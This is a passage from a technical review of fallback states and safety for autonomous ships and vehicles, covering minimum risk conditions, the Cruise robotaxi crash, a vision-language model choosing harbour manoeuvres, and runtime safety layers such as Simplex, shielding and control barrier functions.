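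A surveyor can check much of this on paper, because the record attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table for its fallback states, the conditions for entering them, the response, and any order in which the ship should try them. Paragraph 9.6.2 of the Code could confuse whoever fills in the table, because it describes operating at a reduced performance level as a fallback state, whereas under section 8.3 the same ship would count as degraded as long as it stays within its envelope.

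### Where normal operation ends

The EMSA studies predate the Code and use three conditions: normal, abnormal and minimum risk. A disruption, such as worsening weather or the loss of a propulsion system, moves the ship from the normal to the abnormal condition. If the ship can't handle the disruption, it then enters the minimum risk condition. "Abnormal" corresponds roughly to IMO's degraded state.

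Designers set the boundaries by specifying, for each of the ship's functions, when it stops being normal and when the ship should abandon it. Øie (2020), in the summary volume of the same study, recommends doing this even for radio contact with other vessels, by defining what counts as failed communication and which minimum risk condition should follow. If no operator answers an alarm within a set time, that can also be a boundary, and the ship should have a minimum risk condition available.

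Øie and colleagues add several design rules:

- Failures that designers expect more than once a year should not force the ship into a minimum risk condition. The ship should handle them as part of normal operation or as abnormal situations.
- The available conditions should form a hierarchy, so that if the ship can't enter one or it fails, the ship moves to the next.
- The last resort should normally be a state that the ship can sustain indefinitely. Holding position on thrusters fails this test eventually, because the fuel runs out.
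- In congested waters, the ship should have at least two conditions available at any time.

The once-a-year rule is hard for learned monitors to meet if it covers false alarms as well as equipment failures. At 36,000 checks a day, as on the hypothetical ship in the previous section, a monitor that triggers a fallback directly could raise no more than one false alarm in about 13 million checks. No monitor in the previous section came close to that rate on a single check. A doubtful reading should therefore lead first to a minor response, such as slowing down or asking an operator, and only persistent or corroborated doubt should send the ship into a fallback state.

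Designers can also define a boundary incorrectly or leave it out, and Øie warns that the system may then raise its alarm too late or not at all. One recommended safeguard is a master system that tracks the combined condition of the ship's subsystems, since several minor faults can add up to a serious one. Another is to keep the system that takes the ship into a minimum risk condition separate from the main navigation system.

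These recommendations come from expert workshops and fault trees. DNV GL did not quantify the risks, because the ships were concepts and there was too little data. The recommendations are sensible, but the studies can't show how often a ship that follows them would end up in the wrong state.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise published the findings in January 2024.

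A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into a robotaxi's path. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted this, according to Carrier Management (2024). The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. It could have stayed there, but its software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, so it pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side collision. Fortune (2024) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned between its wheels.

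Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. Afterwards, most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera until the final stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where pulling over would gain little.

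As with the misread diver flag, nothing was broken, and Exponent found no problem with the sensors or with maintenance. The fallback was a reasonable response to a side collision. But unlike staying put, it required the software to identify the type of impact correctly and to determine what was under the car before moving.

A vehicle should not always stop when its software is unsure, since a car that stops on a railway crossing is in great danger. After a collision, however, a vehicle should not move until it has established what it hit. An unexplained bump at sea raises the same problem, because anyone in the water may be close to the propeller.

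California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, part of the department's reasoning was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car moved forward again and dragged the pedestrian. Koopman (2024) reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and it moved Cruise's technical staff into its own work on driver assistance.

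### Whether a minimal risk condition needs a floor

Pulling over is the standard example of how a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. People disagree about whether stopping in a live traffic lane should also count.

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 3, a person has to take over when the system can't continue. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Under J3016, that condition can vary with the failure, the design domain and the circumstances.

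The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects that this makes level 4 a tautology. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argues that if a minimal risk condition is whatever a system can manage at the time, every system that reliably stops the car achieves one. A car that halts in its lane when the driver fails to respond, long the standard example of level 3, would then be level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist.

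His remedy is to split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the car can do with everything as it is, including any failure of its driving system. The *expected* condition takes account of the road and the rest of the car but makes no allowance for the driving system's own limits. Smith would set a floor under the expected condition: the car should stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the car prevents it. He gives three examples:

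| Event | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

The car stops in its lane in all three cases. Smith agrees that it should, but he counts the third as a failure of the driving system. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a manufacturer may count as success. This matters because a company that calls its system level 4 is promising that nobody needs to take over.

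The case for discretion in choosing a fallback is that circumstances vary widely. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from the industry group Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, ties the appropriate behaviour to the environment and the condition of the vehicle. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" whose form depends heavily on the design domain. A proposed international standard listed in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems* includes the straight stop and the in-lane stop among its minimal risk manoeuvres. A rule that favours the shoulder could also encourage designers to make a car change lanes after it has lost much of its sensing.

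The Cruise crash does not favour discretion over Smith's floor, because both would have allowed the car to stop in its lane, which would have been safer than pulling over. The floor allows this when something prevents a safe move to the kerb, and here a person was trapped under the car. The software had not detected that she was there. A floor sets the standard for judging where a car stops, but the car also needs a separate check that it can get there without hurting anyone.

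Smith also acknowledges that it can be hard in practice to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Even so, his proposal seems better for classification, because level 4 promises little without some minimum standard. His distinction also applies to ships, although they have no hard shoulder. If a ship drifts because its rudder has broken, no navigator could do better. But if it drifts because its learned model can't interpret the scene, its navigation system has failed, even if drifting was the safest choice left. IMO's limit on intolerable risk also acts as a minimum standard, but it is based on the level of danger instead of where the ship stops.

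Smith has since grown more frustrated with the term "minimal risk condition", and *Comparing Robotaxis* calls the concept "rather hopelessly confused". After Waymo's robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut, he wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had been pushing for a minimum standard in J3016 for four years. He also regretted that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". The new term would be weaker, since a car can mitigate a risk and still stop in a bad place.

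J3016 is under revision. DIN, the German standards body, says the joint project began in August 2023, and ISO has marked its equivalent standard as due for revision. In July 2026 the ISO catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as the published one, so the question of a floor remains open.

The United Nations formally approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). SAE had already used the term "mitigated risk condition" in April in *ADS* (2026), its comments on the UN group's draft reporting rules. SAE pointed out that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop, or require companies to report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in such a place.

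## Letting a vision-language model choose the fallback manoeuvre

A fixed fallback gives the same response to every alert, even though the right response depends on what the scene means. Holding position may suit a boat that meets a keep-out sign, but a boat beside a burning quay should move away. Christensen and colleagues therefore built Semantic Lookout, in which a vision-language model chooses the manoeuvre. The system operates from the alert until a remote operator takes control.

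### From the alert to the joystick

The researchers used milliAmpere1, a five-metre electric ferry prototype, in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. The model does not steer the boat freely. Other software prepares a short list of paths, and the model picks from it:

1. An alert arrives, and the system takes one image from the forward camera.
2. A second network labels every pixel as water or not water, which produces a *water mask*.
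3. The software generates short, straight paths ahead of the bow and projects them onto the image. It keeps a path only if every visible point lies on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
4. It reduces these to at most 15 well-spaced paths and draws them on the image with numbers. Option 0 is holding position.
5. The vision-language model receives the numbered image. It returns a hazard description, the implications and a proposed action, each in 15 words or fewer, with an option number and a confidence.
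6. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot, half its usual speed, until the operator takes over or the alert clears. It does not replan on the way.

The 40-pixel margin is a rough safeguard because it spans many metres in the distance but very little close to the boat, where a collision is most likely. The researchers expect a production system to add sensors that measure range. Every path also leads forwards, so the boat can't back away from a hazard.

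If the model's answer is late or invalid, or if no path passes the checks, the boat holds position and the system notifies the remote operations centre. In the offline tests of path choice, the researchers queried each model three times per scene and used the option it chose at least twice. If all three answers differed, they defaulted to holding position. On the water, the boat acted on a single answer.

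The operator can override the manoeuvre with a joystick at any time. The system blends the two commands:

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

Here τ<sub>m</sub> is the machine's command, τ<sub>h</sub> is the operator's, and τ<sub>d</sub> is the resulting command sent to the thrusters. When the joystick moves past a small threshold, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. The joystick therefore has half its effect at once and its full effect at the end of the transition, when the machine's share reaches zero.

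If the machine is pushing ahead and the operator pulls back equally hard, the boat at first still gets half a push ahead. The commands cancel when α reaches one third, and only beyond that does the operator's command overcome the machine's. At one knot the machine's commands are probably gentle, so a firm pull would take effect sooner, but the override is still looser than "immediate" suggests. Control also returns to the machine once the joystick has been idle for the transition time. That helps if the signal drops out, but it may surprise an operator who lets go to look around.

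### Describing a hazard and choosing a path

The test set had 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, and an AI image editor added the fires and signs. The researchers tested ten models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered.

The first experiment measured scene understanding on a scale from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half the score, and the implications and the proposed action counted for a quarter each. GPT-5 graded the answers, which were not labelled by company, against a human-written text. GPT-5 itself scored highest, reaching 0.87 with either 30 or 59 seconds of reasoning. GPT-4.1 reached 0.83 in under six seconds, so most of the extra time gained very little.

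The scores behind these averages varied widely by hazard. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 scored 0.97 on fires, 0.98 on signs and 0.92 on people in the water, but only 0.59 on diver flags. Across all configurations, 64% of the answers about flags and 30% of those about people in the water were in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 1% for fires. Small flags and distant swimmers take up few pixels and are easy to miss. Some low-scoring answers still sounded sensible because "slow down and keep clear" is decent advice in almost any situation. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score on flags from 0.51 to 0.62 but increased the delay from 7 seconds to 68.

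In the second experiment, at least 11 people looked at each scene and marked the options they found acceptable. An option counted as acceptable if 60% of them marked it. GPT-5 with low reasoning did best, choosing an acceptable option in 68% of scenes (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). Always holding position was acceptable in 45% (31% to 60%), and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50% (35% to 65%). These intervals overlap. The 68% is also the best of 21 results on the same 40 scenes, so it probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

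The results by hazard, in scenes out of ten, are less flattering:

| Hazard | GPT-5, low reasoning | Always hold position | Always turn to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A rule that ignores the scene's meaning did slightly better than the best model on flags and swimmers, two hazards for which meaning matters greatly. The difference of one or two scenes in ten could be chance, and the rule's choice, turning to starboard, was never among the raters' favourite options for a flag. The rule failed on nine of the ten signs, so it could not replace the model. The table also shows a weakness in the defaults, because holding position, the response to a timeout or an invalid answer, was acceptable in only one flag scene.

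GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for scene understanding but didn't choose manoeuvres well. On all four hazards, its results matched those of always holding position, which suggests that it held position nearly everywhere. The prompt is partly responsible, since it included an instruction to hold position when uncertain. However, a prompt that encouraged movement lowered GPT-5's share of acceptable choices from 68% to 59%, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation for poor choices.

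A model can generate advice to keep clear of a flag without identifying which of 16 numbered options does so. To choose well, it has to locate the hazard in the image and estimate how close each path passes to it. *Vision and Language* (2026), which covers similar methods for cars, also identifies reliably turning meaning into safe action as the main challenge, ahead of describing the scene.

### Ten fires and five runs on the water

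In the third experiment, Christensen and colleagues simulated where each response would take the boat in the ten fire scenes. The table gives the average change in the boat's distance from the fire, in metres.

| Response | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | −0.3 | +1.1 | +3.5 |
| Hold position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn to starboard | −2.6 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
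| Keep course | −4.0 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

On average, the two simple steering rules moved the boat closer to the fire, while the model's choices moved it 3.5 metres farther away. That is a small gain for a minute in which the boat could travel 31 metres. Results with the model ranged from 19.5 metres farther away in the best scene to 0.9 metres closer in the worst, so a few scenes account for much of the average. The simulated fires did not spread or drift.

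The fourth experiment tested the system on the water in five runs past a diver flag. GPT-5 with medium reasoning took about 30 seconds to answer. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the model identified the flag on the buoy and chose a path down the middle of the channel. The operator then took over and docked. The method assumes that the boat starts from rest. On a ship already under way, the image would be out of date by the time the model answered.

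The researchers raised all five alerts by hand, so the runs did not test detection. The evidence for the automatic alert is a small embedding test in the paper's appendix, in which the monitor caught all ten anomalies. The 95% interval for its detection rate still extends down to about 72%. The test also used a different set of images, so it is unclear how often the monitor would notice a small diver flag.

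The five operators also gave interviews. They came from the researchers' own organisation, and three had never driven a boat. Each had to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, one of which had raised an alert. All five recognised the anomaly to some extent, took over safely and reached the dock. However, several did not know whether the machine was steering or only making a suggestion, which is a problem when the joystick shares control. They found the model's explanation too long to read under pressure. Those who watched either the camera or the map tended to miss what appeared on the other. The operators asked for the hazard and the boat's path to appear on the camera image.

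### What newer models would change

The newest models in the harbour study date from 2025, and their successors are considerably better. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Frontier models had made significant progress on the exam in the preceding six months, according to Google’s *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

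Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and required a model to consistently answer correctly across the variants and repeated tries. The top five models averaged 86% by that standard. This stricter figure is more relevant to a fallback, because the boat acts on one answer and hazards look slightly different each time. The exam is deliberately hard for models, since each family grew from a question that at least one model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

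Results from other 2026 benchmarks differ on how well models judge a scene. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about spatial relations, such as which object is closer, compared with 87% for people. Choosing a path depends heavily on judging distances, and on questions that involved a distance threshold, the model scored 86% and people scored 71%. These comparisons are approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

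The same model scored 54% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of implicit visual cues, while people scored 93%, according to the Russian-language report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). One type of question is whether a car will fit through the gap between parked cars. Perception failures caused 94% of the errors. Neither more computation nor cropping the image to imitate a closer look helped much.

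A 2026 model would probably choose better paths in the harbour scenes, especially once it had recognised the hazard. It is harder to predict how much better it would be at noticing a small flag, because perception is still the main source of errors on easy questions.

### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

Besides using a faster model, designers can shorten the wait by having the system do its slow reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* describes FORTRESS, a system that does this. During normal operation, a vision-language model searches the camera image for places that fit a written strategy, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone that needs to land, and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists dangers that might arise in the area, such as high temperature or people nearby. The system then uses embeddings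 to set a threshold for each danger, so it can later reject any place whose description is too similar to that danger.

When an alarm comes, a conventional planner looks for a route around the rejected areas to a stored place. If it finds none, it tries another place. On a real drone, the steps that could be done in advance were finding places, which took about 6 seconds, listing dangers, which took 4 to 16 seconds, and setting thresholds, which took 4 to 5 seconds. After the alarm, the safety check took about 0.01 seconds and the planning 1.3 seconds.

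The researchers also tested the safety check on written descriptions of scenes that an autonomous boat might meet. With the best embedding model, it correctly classified 97% of the dangerous descriptions and 97% of the safe ones. The best result from asking a reasoning model directly was an average of 83% across the two groups. But that embedding model averaged only 73% on data from a legged robot in a room under construction, where another embedding model reached 90%. Designers would therefore need test data from their own setting to know which embedding model to use.

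Naming specific dangers helps considerably. When the researchers replaced the list of ten with the single word "Safe", the best average on boats fell from 97% to 56%. *Vision and Language* reports a similar effect in driving, where prompts for specific categories of hazard caused fewer false alarms than one broad "hazard" prompt.

FORTRESS still depends on people to write the strategies, and it surrounds each danger with a fixed zone that can't follow a moving hazard. The boat test used only text, so it did not show whether a camera system would recognise a diver flag. Semantic Lookout examines the actual scene after the alert, so it may handle hazards that nobody listed, but the wait is longer. Christensen and colleagues recommend checking the scene repeatedly with a model that answers in under 10 seconds, and using a slower model when there is time.

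Neither system gives a language model direct control of the motors. In both, other software rules out paths that would hit an obstacle, which limits the damage a bad answer can do. In the harbour, however, the water mask treats the water above a diver as clear, so the permitted paths can include one directly over the diver.

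## Safety layers that can take control from the learned model

In the harbour trials, the vision-language model could only pick from paths that simpler software had already checked. A safety layer applies this kind of check to every command from a learned controller. The learned controller steers only while the layer can show that a backup controller could still keep the vessel safe. Otherwise the layer changes or replaces the command.

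Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. Its main attraction is that developers don't have to prove the learned controller itself safe, which is very hard for a large neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking the layer doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that developers needn't repeat the check when they change that controller. Developers still want some confidence in the main controller, since the layer is not a substitute for it.

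### Keeping a way out

F-16 fighters have one such layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which can take control from the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

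The layer has to act while a recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no safety limit, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which the controller can keep the system within those limits indefinitely.

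The Simplex architecture puts this into practice with a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

If the vessel is in the safe set now, the backup controller can keep it safe from its current state, and the switch blocks any command that would take it out of the set, so the same holds at the next step. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Returning it immediately can make the system switch rapidly between controllers and wear out the machinery, so some designs wait until a specified condition is met or a person approves.

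ASTM International, a standards body, based its F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft on Simplex. The standard's architecture allows several backup functions, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of a no-fly zone. When these conflict, one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might fly into a no-fly zone to avoid the ground. The second edition of F3269 made it possible to use filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

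False alarms also matter for safety layers that take control. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for recoveries to start less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. A large ship whose only backup is to stop may have to start stopping 13 minutes before a predicted collision, when the danger could still pass by itself.

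### Stopping short of a quay

Suppose a vessel approaches a quay at 3 m/s, and its backup controller simply brakes at 0.05 m/s². Braking takes two seconds to start, and the measured distance to the quay may be wrong by five metres. The layer must act at

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t + e = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 0.05} + 3 \times 2 + 5 = 90 + 6 + 5 = 101 \text{ m}$$

where *v* is the speed, *a* the braking, *t* the delay and *e* the position error. At 1 m/s the same formula gives 17 metres, so a slow vessel may go much closer. It can never go closer than five metres, though, because the quay might already be there. To berth, the vessel needs a more precise sensor or a separate docking mode. (The F-16 system has a similar exception and doesn't activate during landings.)

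The next table shows what happens if the layer acts at 101 metres but one of its numbers is wrong. It assumes the position error is the full five metres in the dangerous direction.

| What is wrong | Distance needed | Speed on hitting the quay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 m | 0 |
| Real braking is 0.04 m/s² | 124 m | 1.3 m/s |
| An unnoticed current adds 0.5 m/s towards the quay | 135 m | 1.8 m/s |
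| Both | 165 m | 2.3 m/s |

In every row, the layer calculates correctly and acts when its designers intended. The vessel does not detect the current if it measures its speed through the water instead of over the ground. Measuring the braking during the stop would reveal the weaker brakes, but by then the vessel is already braking as hard as it can.

### Removing, correcting and testing commands

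*Shielding* removes unsafe actions before the learned model chooses. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, trained a model to choose among 18 headings for a vessel in crowded water. Before each choice, their software checks whether each heading would soon lead to a collision with another vessel or a coastline. It then sets the probability of heading *i* to

$$\pi_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

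where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for the heading, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 0 for an unsafe heading and 1 for any other. This is the softmax function with the unsafe options deleted, so the model can't choose them however high it scores them. The shield also roughly halved the training needed. On land, the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes its own work as the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

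A *control barrier function* corrects the command instead. The designer chooses a function *h* of the vessel's state *x* that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. A command *u* is acceptable if

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0$$

The first term is how fast *h* would change without any command, and the second is the effect of the command. The function α increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Far inside the safe set, *h* may therefore fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command *u*<sub>des</sub>:

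$$u_{act} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

For the quay, *h* can be the distance left over after braking and the 11 metres of allowances, or *h* = *d* − 11 − *v*²/(2 × 0.05). With α(*h*) = 0.05*h*, the inequality becomes a minimum braking level *b*:

$$b \geq 0.05\left(1 - \frac{0.05\,h}{v}\right)$$

At 3 m/s with 60 metres to spare, the vessel does not need to brake. With 30 metres to spare it must brake at half strength or more, and with none to spare, at full strength. If the learned controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. The filter's correction is smoother than a switch, but it can begin at 161 metres, whereas a switch would happen at 101.

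If *h* were the distance to the quay, braking would not appear in the inequality, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. *High-order* barrier functions deal with this delay. *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies them to a simulated vessel in wind, waves and currents based on measurements from the Mediterranean.

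Before a *predictive filter* passes a command, it simulates the entire backup manoeuvre from the state that would follow. The manoeuvre has to stay clear of hazards and end in a condition that the vessel can hold indefinitely. If the filter can't find a new manoeuvre at some later step, the vessel follows the last one that passed. Because the filter checks each manoeuvre, even an unverified neural network can propose them.

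*Reachability analysis* replaces the single simulated track with the set of all states that wind, current or other vessels' choices could produce. Computing that set exactly is often too hard, so software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. This errs on the safe side, but over a long escape the set may grow until no command passes the safety check.

| Layer | What it needs about the vessel | What it needs about the surroundings |
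|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | The states from which the backup works | Where the hazards are and how they could move |
| Shielding | Where each available action leads | The hazards within the time it checks |
| Control barrier function | How each command changes *h*, and the limits of engine and rudder | The hazards' positions and limits on their movement |
| Predictive filter or reachability | How the vessel moves during the whole escape, and a condition it can hold at the end | Clear water along the whole escape, and limits on wind, current and traffic |

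All four mainly guard against immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such filters don't usually check whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. A ship could avoid every collision and still run out of fuel before reaching port.

### Collision rules as a shield

The law requires ships to do more than avoid collisions. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a shield from the COLREGs, the international traffic rules for ships. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to train a controller for a simulated 175-metre container ship.

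They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Their rule for a ship that must give way to crossing traffic is roughly

$$G\big(\text{crossing persists} \Rightarrow F_{[0,130]}(\text{turn to starboard}) \wedge F_{[60,200]}(\text{no collision course})\big)$$

*G* means "at all times" and *F* means "at some point within this interval", with the interval given in seconds. The turn must be at least 20 degrees so that the other ship can see it. Similar rules cover head-on meetings and overtaking, and another requires a ship with right of way to keep its course. Before the controller chooses an action, the software searches for manoeuvres that satisfy the rule in force and removes all other actions.

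An emergency rule overrides the rest. The software computes every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If that region meets the container ship's projected path, an emergency controller takes over. It normally steers the container ship behind the other ship. When the ships are nearly head-on, this would make matters worse, so the controller turns the container ship 90 degrees instead. If the other ship is still some way behind, the controller may speed the container ship up instead.

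The researchers trained ten controllers of each kind and tested them on 600 invented encounters:

| Controller | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision rules | 86.8% | 3.1% | 2.65 |
| Rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.9% | 2.24 |
| Rules in the reward, shield added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Rules in the reward, shield from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

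The shield eliminated collisions, whereas rewarding good behaviour hardly reduced them. When the shield was added only after training, the success rate fell by nearly half, probably because the shield led the controller into situations it had rarely met during training. A safety layer is therefore hard to add at the end of a project. In 49 encounters taken from real traffic records, the shielded controller again had no collisions, but this is weak evidence for the shield because the unshielded controllers collided in only 0.4% of runs.

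The proof covers compliance with the formal rules, while the absence of collisions was shown only in experiments. Krasowski and Althoff explain that the COLREGs define neither how to "minimize risk" in an emergency nor what an invariably safe state (one that stays safe indefinitely) would be. A car can end an emergency manoeuvre by stopping in a safe place, and a checker can verify that it gets there, but there is no agreed equivalent at sea. The proof that the ship obeys the emergency rule is nearly circular because the rule requires an emergency manoeuvre that the researchers had to define themselves.

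The proof also assumes open sea, perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed, and only two ships. With more than two ships, the COLREGs can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn for another, and they don't specify which duty takes priority.

### Filters on real boats

Later researchers have tested safety layers with more vessels and on the water, but they have not extended the proof of rule compliance to crowded traffic. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) returns to including formalized COLREGs in the reward, which encourages compliance but can't guarantee it.

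Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, avoid the gap in the rules by assuming that every other vessel makes the worst possible move. Each boat needs its neighbours' positions and headings and their maximum speeds and turning rates, but not their intentions. It must also be able to move out of the way at least as fast as a neighbour can approach. In simulation, up to four boats at a time crossed a 64-metre circle, with these results per 100,000 encounters:

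| Method | Near misses (under 10 m) | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs behaviours | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter | 174 | 0 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

The combination did best because the rules prevent most close encounters and the filter handles the rest. But the filter was meant to keep boats 15 metres apart, so every near miss means it failed to do so. Paine and colleagues explain that if boats start too close together, or wind and current push them closer, sometimes no command can satisfy the inequality. The filter then relaxes the inequality just enough to find a command, but the separation is no longer guaranteed. The simulated disturbances were also tiny, at most 0.02 m/s.

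*Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) describes the same kind of filter for uncrewed vessels. On the water, three uncrewed boats and one crewed boat repeated the exercise for an hour without a collision, even though the human driver sometimes ignored the rules on purpose. The team has also used the filter around learned behaviours in larger groups, and its human supervisors found those trials less stressful.

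Cui and colleagues tried their shield on a 17-ton vessel at 10 knots, with an operator in the cabin. The coastlines and fixed obstacles were simulated, but the other ships were real. The full system had no collisions, but a version without memory of past observations steered erratically and collided despite the shield. The shield modelled the vessel as moving in a straight line along the chosen heading, but a real vessel takes time to turn and slides sideways.

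### When the layer has the wrong picture

The main objection to all these layers is that their proofs apply to a mathematical model of the world, and the inputs to that model often come from learned perception. If a camera model places the quay 30 metres too far away, the layer acts when the vessel is 71 metres from the quay instead of 101, and the vessel hits it at about 1.6 m/s. Krasowski and Althoff's controllers received perfect observations, so their results show that the shield can correct bad decisions, but not whether it can cope with perception errors.

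One solution is to set limits on the errors and require the inequality to hold for every error within them. In the quay example, allowing for a current of up to 0.5 m/s and braking as weak as 0.04 m/s² means the safety layer has to act at 165 metres. The guarantee then holds as long as the errors stay within those limits. This works well for quantities that engineers can measure in trials, but less well for a learned detector, because the detector may miss an object entirely and the system can't keep a margin around an object that isn't in the model.

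Independent sensors help with some of those cases. A chart and a radar can locate a quay without the camera, and radar can find most ships, but neither will reliably find a swimmer.

Safety margins can also widen as perception becomes less certain. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the collision zone as uncertainty grows, while leaving room to brake or turn. In simulation, the vessel succeeded in 82% of runs among ten other ships, more ships than it had met in training. This is a harder test than two ships with perfect observations, but a failure rate of 18% is still far too high for service. The method also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, because the margin will be too narrow if the perception model is confident but wrong.

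None of the three replies works for the buoy with the diver flag, because the error is about what the object means, not where it is. Designers could make ships keep as far from every buoy as from a diver, but then a ship could not use a channel marked by buoys.

The objection means that a ship can't be called "provably safe" just because it has such a layer, but the layer is still useful. It makes safety depend on a shorter list of things, such as braking, delay, current and position, rather than on everything the learned controller might do. Engineers can mostly test the things on that list, though perception remains a weakness.

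### Filters built on learned world models

Some hazards are easy to recognise in an image but hard to express as a distance or a speed. A safety layer can account for them by using a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds a safety filter inside such a model. A classifier labels some of the model's internal states as failures, and the filter looks for actions that the model predicts will avoid them. In one experiment each state had 544 numbers, too many for an exact reachability calculation, so the filter uses an approximation and lacks the proof that made the simpler layers attractive.

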